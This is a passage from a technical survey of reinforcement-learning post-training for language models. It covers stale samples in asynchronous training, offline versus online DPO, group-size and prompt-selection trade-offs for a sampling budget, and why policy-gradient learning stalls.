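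Truncation has a bias that more samples cannot remove. Suppose a response had a probability of 1% under the old policy and has 10% under the current one. Its weight is 10, but a threshold of 2 cuts the weight to 2, so the response counts as if its current probability were 2%, however large the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes capping the average weight of a group instead. If the average exceeds the threshold, all the weights in the group are multiplied by the same factor. The average is close to 1 in a large group, so the cap rarely applies and the bias vanishes.

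The weights 10, 1, 1 and 1 show the difference, with a threshold of 2 throughout:

| Method | Weights in the update | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| Truncation | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 |
| Masking | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Capping the group average | 6.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.6 |

Capping the group average does not change the effective sample size (ESS). It makes the step smaller but keeps the direction of the group's gradient, including its noise. In He and colleagues' tests on reasoning tasks, this method performed best among the stable methods when samples were very old.

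### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training runs generation and updates in parallel, usually on separate GPUs. The generation GPUs produce responses continuously and put the finished ones in a buffer. The training GPUs take batches from the buffer, update the policy and regularly send back the new parameters. Updates don't have to wait for the longest responses, but the policy has usually changed by the time a response is used. A response's staleness is the number of updates between its generation and its use in training.

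Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Asynchronous RLHF*, when, to their knowledge, all published RLHF work was synchronous. They first measured how much training on old samples reduced performance. A small policy generated enough summaries of forum posts for $N$ updates, then trained on all of them before generating more. A learned reward model scored the summaries, and a larger reward model evaluated the results.

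PPO's win rate was highest at $N = 1$, nearly as high at $N = 2$, and declined as $N$ rose to 64. All the runs followed the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting policy, so old samples slowed PPO down without worsening that trade-off. Online DPO was the most robust to old samples. In this method, the policy writes two responses, the reward model ranks them, and the update raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Larger policies also tolerated old samples better, but larger reward models didn't help.

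They then trained asynchronously on samples that were one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached the same win rate as in synchronous training, 57.2%, in 38% less time. On school mathematics with checked answers, a 1-billion-parameter model took 129 minutes instead of 218 and was just as accurate. The synchronous chatbot run was easy to beat, however, because its generation GPU sat idle during updates and its seven training GPUs sat idle during generation.

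Allowing a little staleness gives most of the speed-up. Lu and colleagues derive a bound on the time per step that divides the wait for the longest response by $\alpha + 1$, where $\alpha$ is the largest staleness allowed. If that wait takes up half of a synchronous step, $\alpha = 1$ saves a quarter of the step time, $\alpha = 3$ saves 37.5%, and no value can save more than half. In their experiments, a small $\alpha$ often gave nearly the full gain. Training was up to 2.24 times as fast on tasks with verifiable rewards and up to 2.72 times as fast on agent tasks.

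*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) counts the updates that happen while the policy is generating a response separately from those that happen while the finished response waits in the buffer. Suppose the policy generates half of a response at version 10 and the other half at version 12. If training has reached version 13 when the response is finished and version 17 when it is used in an update, its average staleness from generation is 2, and waiting adds 4. When the buffer always holds more responses than the next update needs, the waiting adds staleness without speeding up training.

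The PACE method discards surplus responses based on staleness, but it counts staleness from generation only to the extent that the policy now gives the text a different probability. Long responses age most during generation, so a rule based on age alone would remove hard problems from the training data. In training on mathematics, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

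### How stale samples make training collapse

Old samples can destabilize training as well as slow it. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using samples up to 10 updates old and response-level weights truncated at 8. The effective sample size (ESS) declined and then collapsed. The policy then moved rapidly away from the one that generated the samples, and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same sequence in runs on school mathematics and arithmetic puzzles.

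Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ESS relative to its value with fresh samples. If the ESS falls from 90% of the batch to 22.5%, the learning rate is halved. They also use a new baseline, which extends the variance-minimizing formula to weighted samples:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the score function of response $i$. Computing it adds 19% to the step time.

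With both changes and samples at most two updates old, a model that solved mathematics problems using tools matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Each step was about 1.8 times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from needing 220 steps instead of 300. The reduction in steps is less certain because the test, the 2025 AIME, has only 30 questions. On competition mathematics with a staleness of up to 10, the method reached 71.6% accuracy in 92.8 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134.4 GPU-hours. Training remained stable even at a staleness of 128, but the speed gains levelled off by 10.

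The learning rate matters because it determines how far the policy moves in a given number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. They used GRPO without any special correction for staleness and sent new parameters to the generating GPUs only every $S$ updates. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse:

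| Synchronization interval $S$ | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which the synchronization interval $S$ times the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ stayed stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is thus roughly inversely proportional to $S$. Most settings had a single run and the grid is coarse, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the trend. The trend also suggests a limit to how much asynchrony can help. If halving the learning rate halves the progress per update, the extra updates needed with a longer interval may take more time than the interval saves in waiting.

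Among the runs that collapsed, the timing of the collapse depended on the learning rate, not the interval. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the run improved at first and collapsed after 320 updates, so it would have looked stable in a test of 300 updates. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

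The mismatch between the two policies depends on software as well as on the number of updates. Yang and colleagues split the logarithm of each token's ratio into a part from policy updates and a part from differences between the generation and training software. The software part can be nonzero even when the parameters are identical, because the two systems round numbers differently or, in mixture-of-experts models, send a token through different parts of the network. In their experiments with a mixture-of-experts model, a run that gave the generation software new parameters every eight updates peaked at a benchmark score of about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14. An otherwise identical run that did this after every update stayed near 0.30.

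All these collapses happened with verifiable rewards, and Huang and colleagues used no KL penalty. The summaries in *Asynchronous RLHF* were also much shorter than reasoning responses. The thresholds may therefore be quite different for RLHF with a learned reward.

### What DeepSeek does

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the company now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. Generation and training alternate on the same GPUs. As soon as enough responses are finished, the system interrupts the others at the current token, updates the policy and resumes them under the new parameters. It keeps their stored intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the text, so the new policy builds on calculations made by the old one.

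DeepSeek limits the share of off-policy data and masks tokens that are too stale, but the report gives no values for the staleness limits. Short responses finish first and dominate the early batches. To counter this bias, the system discards some of these early responses and limits how many responses from each dataset can be in progress at once. An earlier version started several extra batches at the beginning and then added one full batch after each update, which made the training metrics oscillate severely. For an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, Huang and colleagues describe a rule that masks a response only if its advantage is negative and the geometric mean of its token ratios is too large. PPO's clipping does not cap the weight in this case.

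### Training on a fixed dataset

If the policy never writes new responses during training, staleness grows with every update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was designed for this case. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

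The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the incomputable $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the policy under training in place of $\pi_{\text{best}}$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

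This method needs no separate reward model, no generation during training and no importance weights, because the loss is meaningful for any pair of responses, whoever wrote them. But the loss does not directly constrain responses outside the dataset. For example, it improves if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, even though the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody has compared.

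Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two kinds of training with the same loss, a close relative of DPO's. Offline training used a fixed set of human comparisons. Online training used pairs of responses generated by the current policy and ranked by a preference model trained on the same comparisons, so neither method had more human data.

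Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It was also generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers tuned the settings only for offline training, which makes the result more convincing. However, they did not equalize computation, and online training needs more of it.

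In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the policy that generates the responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with checked answers and, separately, on chat prompts with a learned reward model. The chat results are win rates on AlpacaEval, a test judged by a language model.

| Training | Writing policy updated | Mathematics (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
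|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline training was clearly the worst with both kinds of reward. On mathematics, however, updating the model that generates the samples every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, so the samples did not have to be perfectly fresh. Some of the DPO runs also updated the reference policy, which changes the objective as well as the samples. GRPO ran only on fresh samples because PPO's justification for token weights relies on a separate advantage for each token, which GRPO lacks.

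Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Online samples might cover more kinds of response, or the fixed datasets might contain too many poor ones, but neither explanation was enough by itself. The gap remained with larger policies and generally persisted with a different type of loss. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses themselves. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this result. Fixed comparisons may never include the mistakes that the current policy makes, whereas comparisons of its own responses can reveal them.

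Defenders of offline training reply that the right dataset can make up for this. Tang and colleagues themselves found that offline training improved when the responses came from a policy close to the starting one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to do this that takes little compute, in which the policy writes one batch of responses before training and the resulting pairs join an existing dataset. *OffSeeker* (2026) goes further for research agents, where online training is especially expensive. The starting model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four pairs. Filtering left about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

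The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues is a hard test of this reply because their offline runs already used responses from the starting policy and, for chat, paired the best response with the worst. Offline DPO still finished 5 points behind online DPO on mathematics and 30 points behind on chat. Better filtering or more varied prompts might narrow these gaps, but a dataset generated before training cannot contain the mistakes the policy learns to make later.

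## Dividing a sampling budget

A run that trains on fresh samples can spend the same number of responses in many ways. If each update uses $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, and the run makes $M$ updates, the total is

$$C = B \cdot G \cdot M$$

A million responses are enough for about 977 updates with 128 prompts and groups of 8, or about 122 updates with 32 prompts and groups of 256. More updates give the policy more chances to improve and then learn from its improved responses. More prompts per update reduce the noise from the choice of prompts. Larger groups give a more accurate gradient for each prompt and are more likely to include a rare correct response. Researchers disagree about whether the best group size depends on the total budget, and many now doubt that every prompt should get the same number of responses.

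### Groups that teach nothing

Under a group baseline, a group whose responses all earn the same reward gives no training signal. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 85% | 27% | 0.003% |
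| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that in ordinary training with groups of 8, most groups were all correct or all wrong. Such groups can also become more common during training, as they did for Xu and Ding. In *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026) saw the share of useful prompts drop sharply partway through a GRPO run, apparently because the model had already learned many of them.

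The table seems to favour large groups because it doesn't hold the total number of responses fixed. Suppose 512 responses are available for prompts with a success rate of 0.02. Spread over 64 prompts, they produce about 9.5 groups with a signal on average. Spread over 8 prompts, they produce about 5.8, and a single prompt can produce only one. The expected number of correct responses is about 10 in every case, so larger groups concentrate the same number on fewer prompts. This is worthwhile only if an accurate gradient for a few prompts is better than a rough one for many.

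### Evidence that the best group size grows with the budget

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a sampling budget. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on math problems with checked answers, using 8 to 2,048 responses per prompt and 32 to 1,024 prompts per update. The main model initially solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard ones in at most one attempt out of 16. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of responses per update and used entropy and KL terms only in the runs on easy problems.

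With 32 prompts per update, small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving and overtook them. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, but it eventually stopped rising. On the easy problems, groups of 512 were still best at the highest budgets, although the tests included groups of up to 2,048. On the hard problems, the best size stopped rising earlier, and groups of 512 ended up worse than smaller ones.

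On easy problems, larger groups mainly raised the share for which all four test responses were correct, so the policy became more reliable. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share with at least one correct response in four (pass@4). Very large groups also used many responses on hard problems that the policy kept failing, which left fewer updates for problems it could learn to solve.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 raised single-response accuracy by 0.4 points and pass@32 by 1.9 points. The paper used one training run per group size, and the run with groups of 16 also used four times as many responses in total.

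The number of prompts per update had less effect than group size. In Cheng and colleagues' runs on easy problems, varying the number of prompts changed the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for group size. The gap was smaller on hard problems, where the changes were 2.2% for the number of prompts and 3.1% for group size. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the group size according to the budget, using the fewest prompts per update that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates.

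It isn't obvious why larger groups should ever be better than more updates. For a single problem, the theory that Cheng and colleagues cite points the other way. The remaining error after $M$ updates shrinks like

$$\frac{a}{GM} + \frac{b}{M}$$

where $a$ depends on the gradient noise and $b$ does not. Doubling $G$ halves only the first term, while doubling $M$ halves both. With many problems, however, an update that helps on one can do damage on another, which the paper calls interference. At equal cost, groups of 8 left some easy problems with success rates near zero by the end of training, although the model had initially solved all of them at least 30% of the time. Groups of 128 spread the progress more evenly.

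One test used 256 responses per prompt to compute the baseline, but only a random 64 of them for the update. The result was about the same as with ordinary groups of 64, and worse than training on all 256, so a more precise baseline does not explain why large groups help. Cheng and colleagues conclude that they help by broadening exploration. But training on all 256 also averages each update over four times as many responses, which would reduce the noise even with a perfect baseline. The test therefore can't separate the effect of exploration from that of noise reduction.

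### The theory of a constant best size

Zhou and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the error formula for group baselines. If an update uses $N = BG$ responses, their bound on the remaining error depends on

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\right)$$

As before, $c_1$ reflects differences between prompts and $c_3$ the error from estimating the baseline. The budget $N$ only scales the whole expression, so the best group size is the same for every budget:

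$$G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

If $c_1 = 1$ and $c_3 = 1{,}024$, for example, the best group size is 32. The formula suggests that the exact size may hardly matter. With $c_2 = 1{,}000$, using groups of 8 or 128 instead would increase the error term by only 7%.

The experiments are too noisy to confirm that the best group size is constant. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics with 1,024 responses per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from 300 to 800 updates, but most differences were not statistically significant even with five runs per setting. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 64 at 1,024 and 2,048 responses per update, and with groups of 128 at 4,096. Each of these settings was run only once, and at the largest budget all six group sizes finished within 0.9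 points of each other. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the best size shifted to 128 because the dataset has a limited number of prompts, a limit they leave out of their theory.

### Five responses or 64

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared only two group sizes, 5 and 64, using a 1-billion-parameter model and problems modelled on school mathematics. Their easy set contained problems the model solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, and their hard set contained problems it solved in at most 8. They trained with each group size until accuracy stopped improving.

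Training with groups of 5 and groups of 64 led to similar final accuracy. The model learned more from each prompt with groups of 64, but groups of 5 needed far less computation to reach comparable results, especially for pass@8 on the hard set. The larger groups caught up only late in training.

The three papers gave up different things in exchange for larger groups:

| Study | Held constant | Cost of a larger group | Result |
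|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, main test | Prompts per update and total responses | Fewer updates | Best size grows, then levels off |
| Zhou and colleagues | Responses per update | Fewer prompts per update | Best size stays roughly the same |
| Bansal and colleagues | All other training settings | More computation per update | Similar final accuracy, with 5 cheaper |

Most of the disagreement comes from these differences in design. Using extra responses to enlarge each group can be better than using them for more updates but worse than using them to cover more prompts.

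One result conflicts with the theory. Cheng and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed number of responses per update, the trade-off Zhou and colleagues studied. On easy problems, the best group size rose with the number of updates, though under the theory it shouldn't. On hard problems, it moved up and down without a clear trend. The conflict may arise because the theory treats $c_1$ and $c_3$ as constants, when both probably change as the policy learns. The theory also assumes a large gradient whenever the policy is far from optimal, which is false for problems the policy almost never solves.

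Bansal and colleagues' result fits the early part of Cheng and colleagues' curves, where small groups were more efficient, but not the later part, where small groups levelled off at lower accuracy. Batch size may be the reason. Bansal and colleagues' standard setup has 512 prompts per update, so even groups of 5 provide 2,560 responses, compared with 256 in Cheng and colleagues' smallest batches. Bansal and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both group sizes. The square-root rule would have made it 3.6 times as high for groups of 64, which might have helped them learn faster.

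Together, the results favour small groups for short runs and larger ones for long runs, but they don't support a specific size. The best size Cheng and colleagues found depended on the model and the amount of data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. Measuring the budget in responses also understates the case for large batches, because GPUs generate responses more efficiently in large batches than in small ones.

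### Choosing which prompts get the responses

The simplest way to avoid wasted groups is dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO. The policy answers more prompts than the update needs, and the software discards every group whose rewards are all equal. Each update then contains only useful groups, but the discarded responses take as much compute to generate as the others. Before any responses are generated, *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses a statistical model of each prompt's progress to predict which prompts are partly solved.

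Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, look for useful prompts with a small number of trial responses. In a typical setting, their method, Pilot-Commit, works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 384 prompts.
2. The software keeps prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75% in this trial, up to a total of 128.
3. The policy writes 48 more responses to each of these prompts.
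4. The update uses all 64 responses per prompt.

This takes 12,288 responses per update, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO. The trial for the next update runs alongside the current one, and surplus prompts can stay in a buffer, so some responses are up to four updates old.

On mathematics problems with checked answers, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer responses than GRPO when groups had 64 or 128 responses. With groups of 16, the factor was only 1.0 to 1.4. The figure of 1.9 comes from a model with 14 billion parameters and is somewhat fragile, because GRPO reached the target only at the final evaluation, after 500 updates and 4.1 million responses. The speedup in time would be larger, about 2.4 times, because each Pilot-Commit step took only 21% longer than a GRPO step despite generating 50% more responses.

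The group size could matter as much as the selection method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Pilot-Commit with groups of 64 needed 1.04 million responses to reach 47.3% accuracy, while plain GRPO with groups of 16 reached 47.1% with 0.63 million. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons of selection methods for neither varying the number of prompts against the group size nor tuning the learning rate for each setting.

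Other methods keep every prompt in the batch but vary the number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues predict each prompt's success rate from its past results and those of similar prompts. They then minimize the total gradient variance, which for RLOO gives each prompt

$$n = 1 + k\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

responses, where $k$ depends on the budget. Suppose 34 responses are available for two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.02. The first gets 26 and the second gets 8.

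*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) bases its allocation on the chance of at least one correct response, $1-(1-p)^n$, and the result is almost the opposite. After eight responses to each prompt, a ninth raises this chance by 0.2 percentage points for the first prompt and 1.7 for the second, so the harder prompt should get it. The two methods differ because a rarely solved prompt has little raw variance, even though its noise is large relative to its signal.

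Nguyen and colleagues' method nevertheless did well in several tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an average of eight responses per prompt, it raised RLOO's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 3.4% to 9.7%. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed, and in one comparison pass@32 on the 2025 AIME fell from 45% to 34%. The predictions and allocation added about 1% to training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that add more overhead, including one that trains a separate model to select prompts and takes 14% longer.

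Zong and colleagues spread one budget over the whole run, so responses saved early can be used later. For each prompt, they estimate the expected value of $p(1-p)$ from its successes and failures so far. A new prompt starts at 0.167. Eight failures in a row lower its value to 0.082, while four successes and four failures raise it to 0.227. A prompt that the policy has always failed keeps some priority, in case its true success rate is low but not zero. A rule that reduces the value of repeated sampling keeps the whole budget from going to a few prompts. The method beat GRPO by 1.5 to 6.0 points on average across four models. But its theoretical guarantee assumes that each prompt's value stays fixed, which isn't true while the policy is learning.

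None of these methods can help with a prompt that the policy never solves, because no way of choosing prompts can create a gradient where the success rate is zero (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*).

### What filtering does to the training distribution

Discarding only tied groups does not change the direction of the average update. Suppose a prompt produces a group with mixed rewards with probability $k$, and its average gradient over all groups is $g$. Tied groups contribute zero, so the average over mixed groups alone is $g/k$. But the prompt's share of the filtered batch is proportional to $k$, which cancels the $1/k$, so filtering scales every prompt's contribution by the same factor. If 60% of groups are tied, the update is 2.5 times as long and averages over more groups with mixed rewards. This argument assumes no KL penalty, through which tied groups would still contribute to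 the gradient.

Stricter filters do change the direction. In Pilot-Commit, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 passes the trial about 99% of the time, while one with a success rate of 0.02 passes only 4% of the time, so the policy trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty. The method also trains on the trial responses, which makes the hard prompts that pass look easier than they are. The prompt with a success rate of 0.02 passes only if at least 2 of its 16 trial responses are correct, so when it passes, its full group of 64 will average nearly 5% correct, more than twice the true rate.

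*ReNCE* (2026) got better results by keeping only prompts with at least 50% wrong responses than by removing only tied groups. However, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling mainly teaches the policy to avoid the wrong responses it has written to hard prompts, and does less to reinforce the rare correct ones. The paper therefore increases the advantages of these correct responses.

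Removing easy prompts carries a different risk. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on hard problems, the model became much worse at easy ones, and including some easy problems largely prevented this. Pilot-Commit permanently drops a prompt if all its trial responses are correct, so a prompt with a true success rate of 95% has a 44% chance of being dropped. Kim and colleagues found that dropping these prompts saved 23% of the responses with practically no loss of accuracy. In a separate GRPO run, 81% of the prompts that the model fully solved in one pass through the data remained fully solved in the next. That is reassuring for mathematics benchmarks, but an assistant also has to keep skills that the benchmarks don't measure. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this concern more directly by giving more responses to prompts that more strongly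 influence performance on a chosen target distribution.

### Budgets with a learned reward model

The formula for zero-signal groups doesn't apply to ordinary RLHF because reward-model scores seldom tie. Filtering out groups whose scores barely differ would be a natural equivalent of dynamic sampling.

Sampling more responses for prompts with widely spread scores is riskier when the scores come from a reward model than when they come from a reliable pass-or-fail check. With a reliable check, mixed results mean that the policy sometimes succeeds. With a reward model, a wide spread can mean that some responses are much better, or that the model's scores for a few of them are badly wrong. In the second case, an adaptive method could use most of its budget on the prompts where the reward is least reliable. Kim and colleagues call learned reward models the most immediate open problem for their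 method, and Nguyen and colleagues also leave noisy rewards to future work.

The results on group size probably carry over to RLHF in part. Zhou and colleagues' formula requires only that rewards are bounded, though the constants would be different. Interference between prompts doesn't depend on the kind of reward either. But on hard problems, large groups help mainly because they are more likely to include a correct response. A reward model can rank responses even when all of them are poor, so RLHF may need smaller groups than mathematics does. Cheng, Zhou, Bansal and their colleagues all used answers that were checked for correctness, so their experiments can't confirm this.

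## Why learning stalls far from the best response

Policy-gradient training can stop improving while much better responses exist, and a more accurate gradient doesn't always help. Local optima, plateaus and early commitment can all cause this, and they all look like a flat line on a chart of training progress. At a local optimum, every small change to the parameters lowers the expected reward. On a plateau, some changes would raise it, but the gradient is so close to zero that progress takes an impractical number of updates. In early commitment, a few chance samples make one response so likely that the policy may never sample the others again.

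### What exact gradients guarantee

The cleanest theory concerns a policy with a separate parameter $\theta_y$, called a logit, for every response. The probability of response $y$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, and theorists call this a tabular softmax policy. For one prompt with average reward $J$, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

As long as the policy sometimes writes worse responses, the best response's reward is above the average, so raising its logit increases the expected reward. The expected reward under this policy therefore has no suboptimal local optima, but it does have plateaus, because the gradient for a response's logit is proportional to the response's current probability. If the policy writes the best response once in a million attempts, that response's logit barely moves.

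Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that exact gradient ascent always reaches the best response in the end. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, the shortfall in average reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{5}{c^2\, t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. If $c$ is 0.1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 50,000 updates. If $c$ is 0.001, it takes 500 million. When the policy starts out uniform over $K$ responses, $c$ is at least $1/K$, which is no comfort when $K$ is $10^{470}$.

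The starting probabilities strongly affect learning even with three responses. Mei and colleagues gave the responses rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy converged quickly to the best response. Swapping the first two probabilities led to a very different path, because the second-best response's logit then rose more than four times as fast as the best response's at the first update.

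A neural network has no separate parameter for each response, so the argument against local optima fails. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls three responses with rewards 0.9, 0 and 1, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$. At $\theta = -2$, the policy produces them 87%, 12% and 1.6% of the time. The gradient of the average reward is negative there, so exact gradient ascent keeps lowering $\theta$, and the probability of the best response falls towards zero. The average reward levels off at 0.9. To approach 1, $\theta$ would first have to rise through values that make the zero-reward response more likely.

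### How sampling noise makes a policy commit

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) replaced the exact gradient with an estimate from one sampled response per update. Plain policy gradient with a tabular softmax policy still converges in probability to the optimum, and its expected shortfall after $t$ updates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

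Two faster methods approach the best response at an exponential rate when gradients are exact. Natural policy gradient rescales the update to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution, and the other method divides the gradient by its length. When gradients are estimated from samples, however, both methods have a positive chance of settling permanently on any response, including the worst one.

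The sampled version of natural policy gradient adds the learning rate times the reward, divided by the response's probability, to the sampled response's logit. For example, suppose two equally likely responses have rewards 1 and 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and there is no baseline. If the policy first draws the worse response, that response's probability jumps to 86%. A second such draw takes it to 95% and a third to 98%. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing the worse response every time gives a chance of about 39% that the policy never draws the better one.

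Plain policy gradient takes smaller steps as one response's probability approaches 1. After $t$ consecutive draws of the worse response, the better one still has a probability of roughly $0.6/t$. That probability falls slowly enough that the policy is certain to draw the better response eventually, although it may take many draws.

Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general: without outside information about which response is best, a method either reaches the optimum with certainty at a rate no better than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach it. The proofs assume positive rewards observed without noise. They also don't transfer directly to RLHF practice, because PPO is often interpreted as approximating natural policy gradient, and the usual optimizer, Adam, also rescales gradients.

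### Vanishing gradients when rewards hardly vary

For language models, an early account of plateaus came from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that the exact gradient for a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J_x\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the response length, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's token scores are to its parameters, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of the policy's responses to that prompt. The expression doesn't include the average reward, so a prompt whose responses all score about 0.1 has as small a gradient as one whose responses all score about 0.9, though only the first has much room for improvement. PPO has the same problem at the start of each iteration, when the policy is identical to the one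 that generated the samples.

The exact gradient is tiny when the policy is far from the best response, so perfect sampling would not help. A group of tied rewards also gives no signal, but a larger group may break the tie.

Razin and colleagues searched GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, for prompts where the rewards of a pretrained model's responses hardly varied. They used the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had a noticeable number of these prompts with low rewards: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (descriptions of tables) and CommonGen (sentences from given words). The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its responses were about equally bad.

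PPO changed rewards less on prompts whose rewards initially had a small standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where prompts with a small initial standard deviation were more common.

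Poor exploration could explain these results equally well, so the researchers built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained small networks on randomly chosen extra labels. For some inputs, the network had not learned the label that later earned the reward. Reinforcement learning made little progress on those inputs even with exact gradients, while supervised fine-tuning quickly learned them.

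With a tabular softmax policy, supervised training on a rare response $y$ avoids this stall because it raises the response's logit at a rate of $1 - \pi(y)$, which is close to 1. The policy gradient changes the same logit at a rate of $\pi(y)(r(y) - J)$, which is close to 0 when $\pi(y)$ is small.

On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 after an initial phase of supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for varied output did not improve the training reward. When the initial phase used only 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual number of steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. None of these rewards came from a model trained on human preferences, and the language models were very small by current standards. The mathematical bound applies to any bounded reward,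 but these experiments don't show how common the problem is in modern RLHF.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

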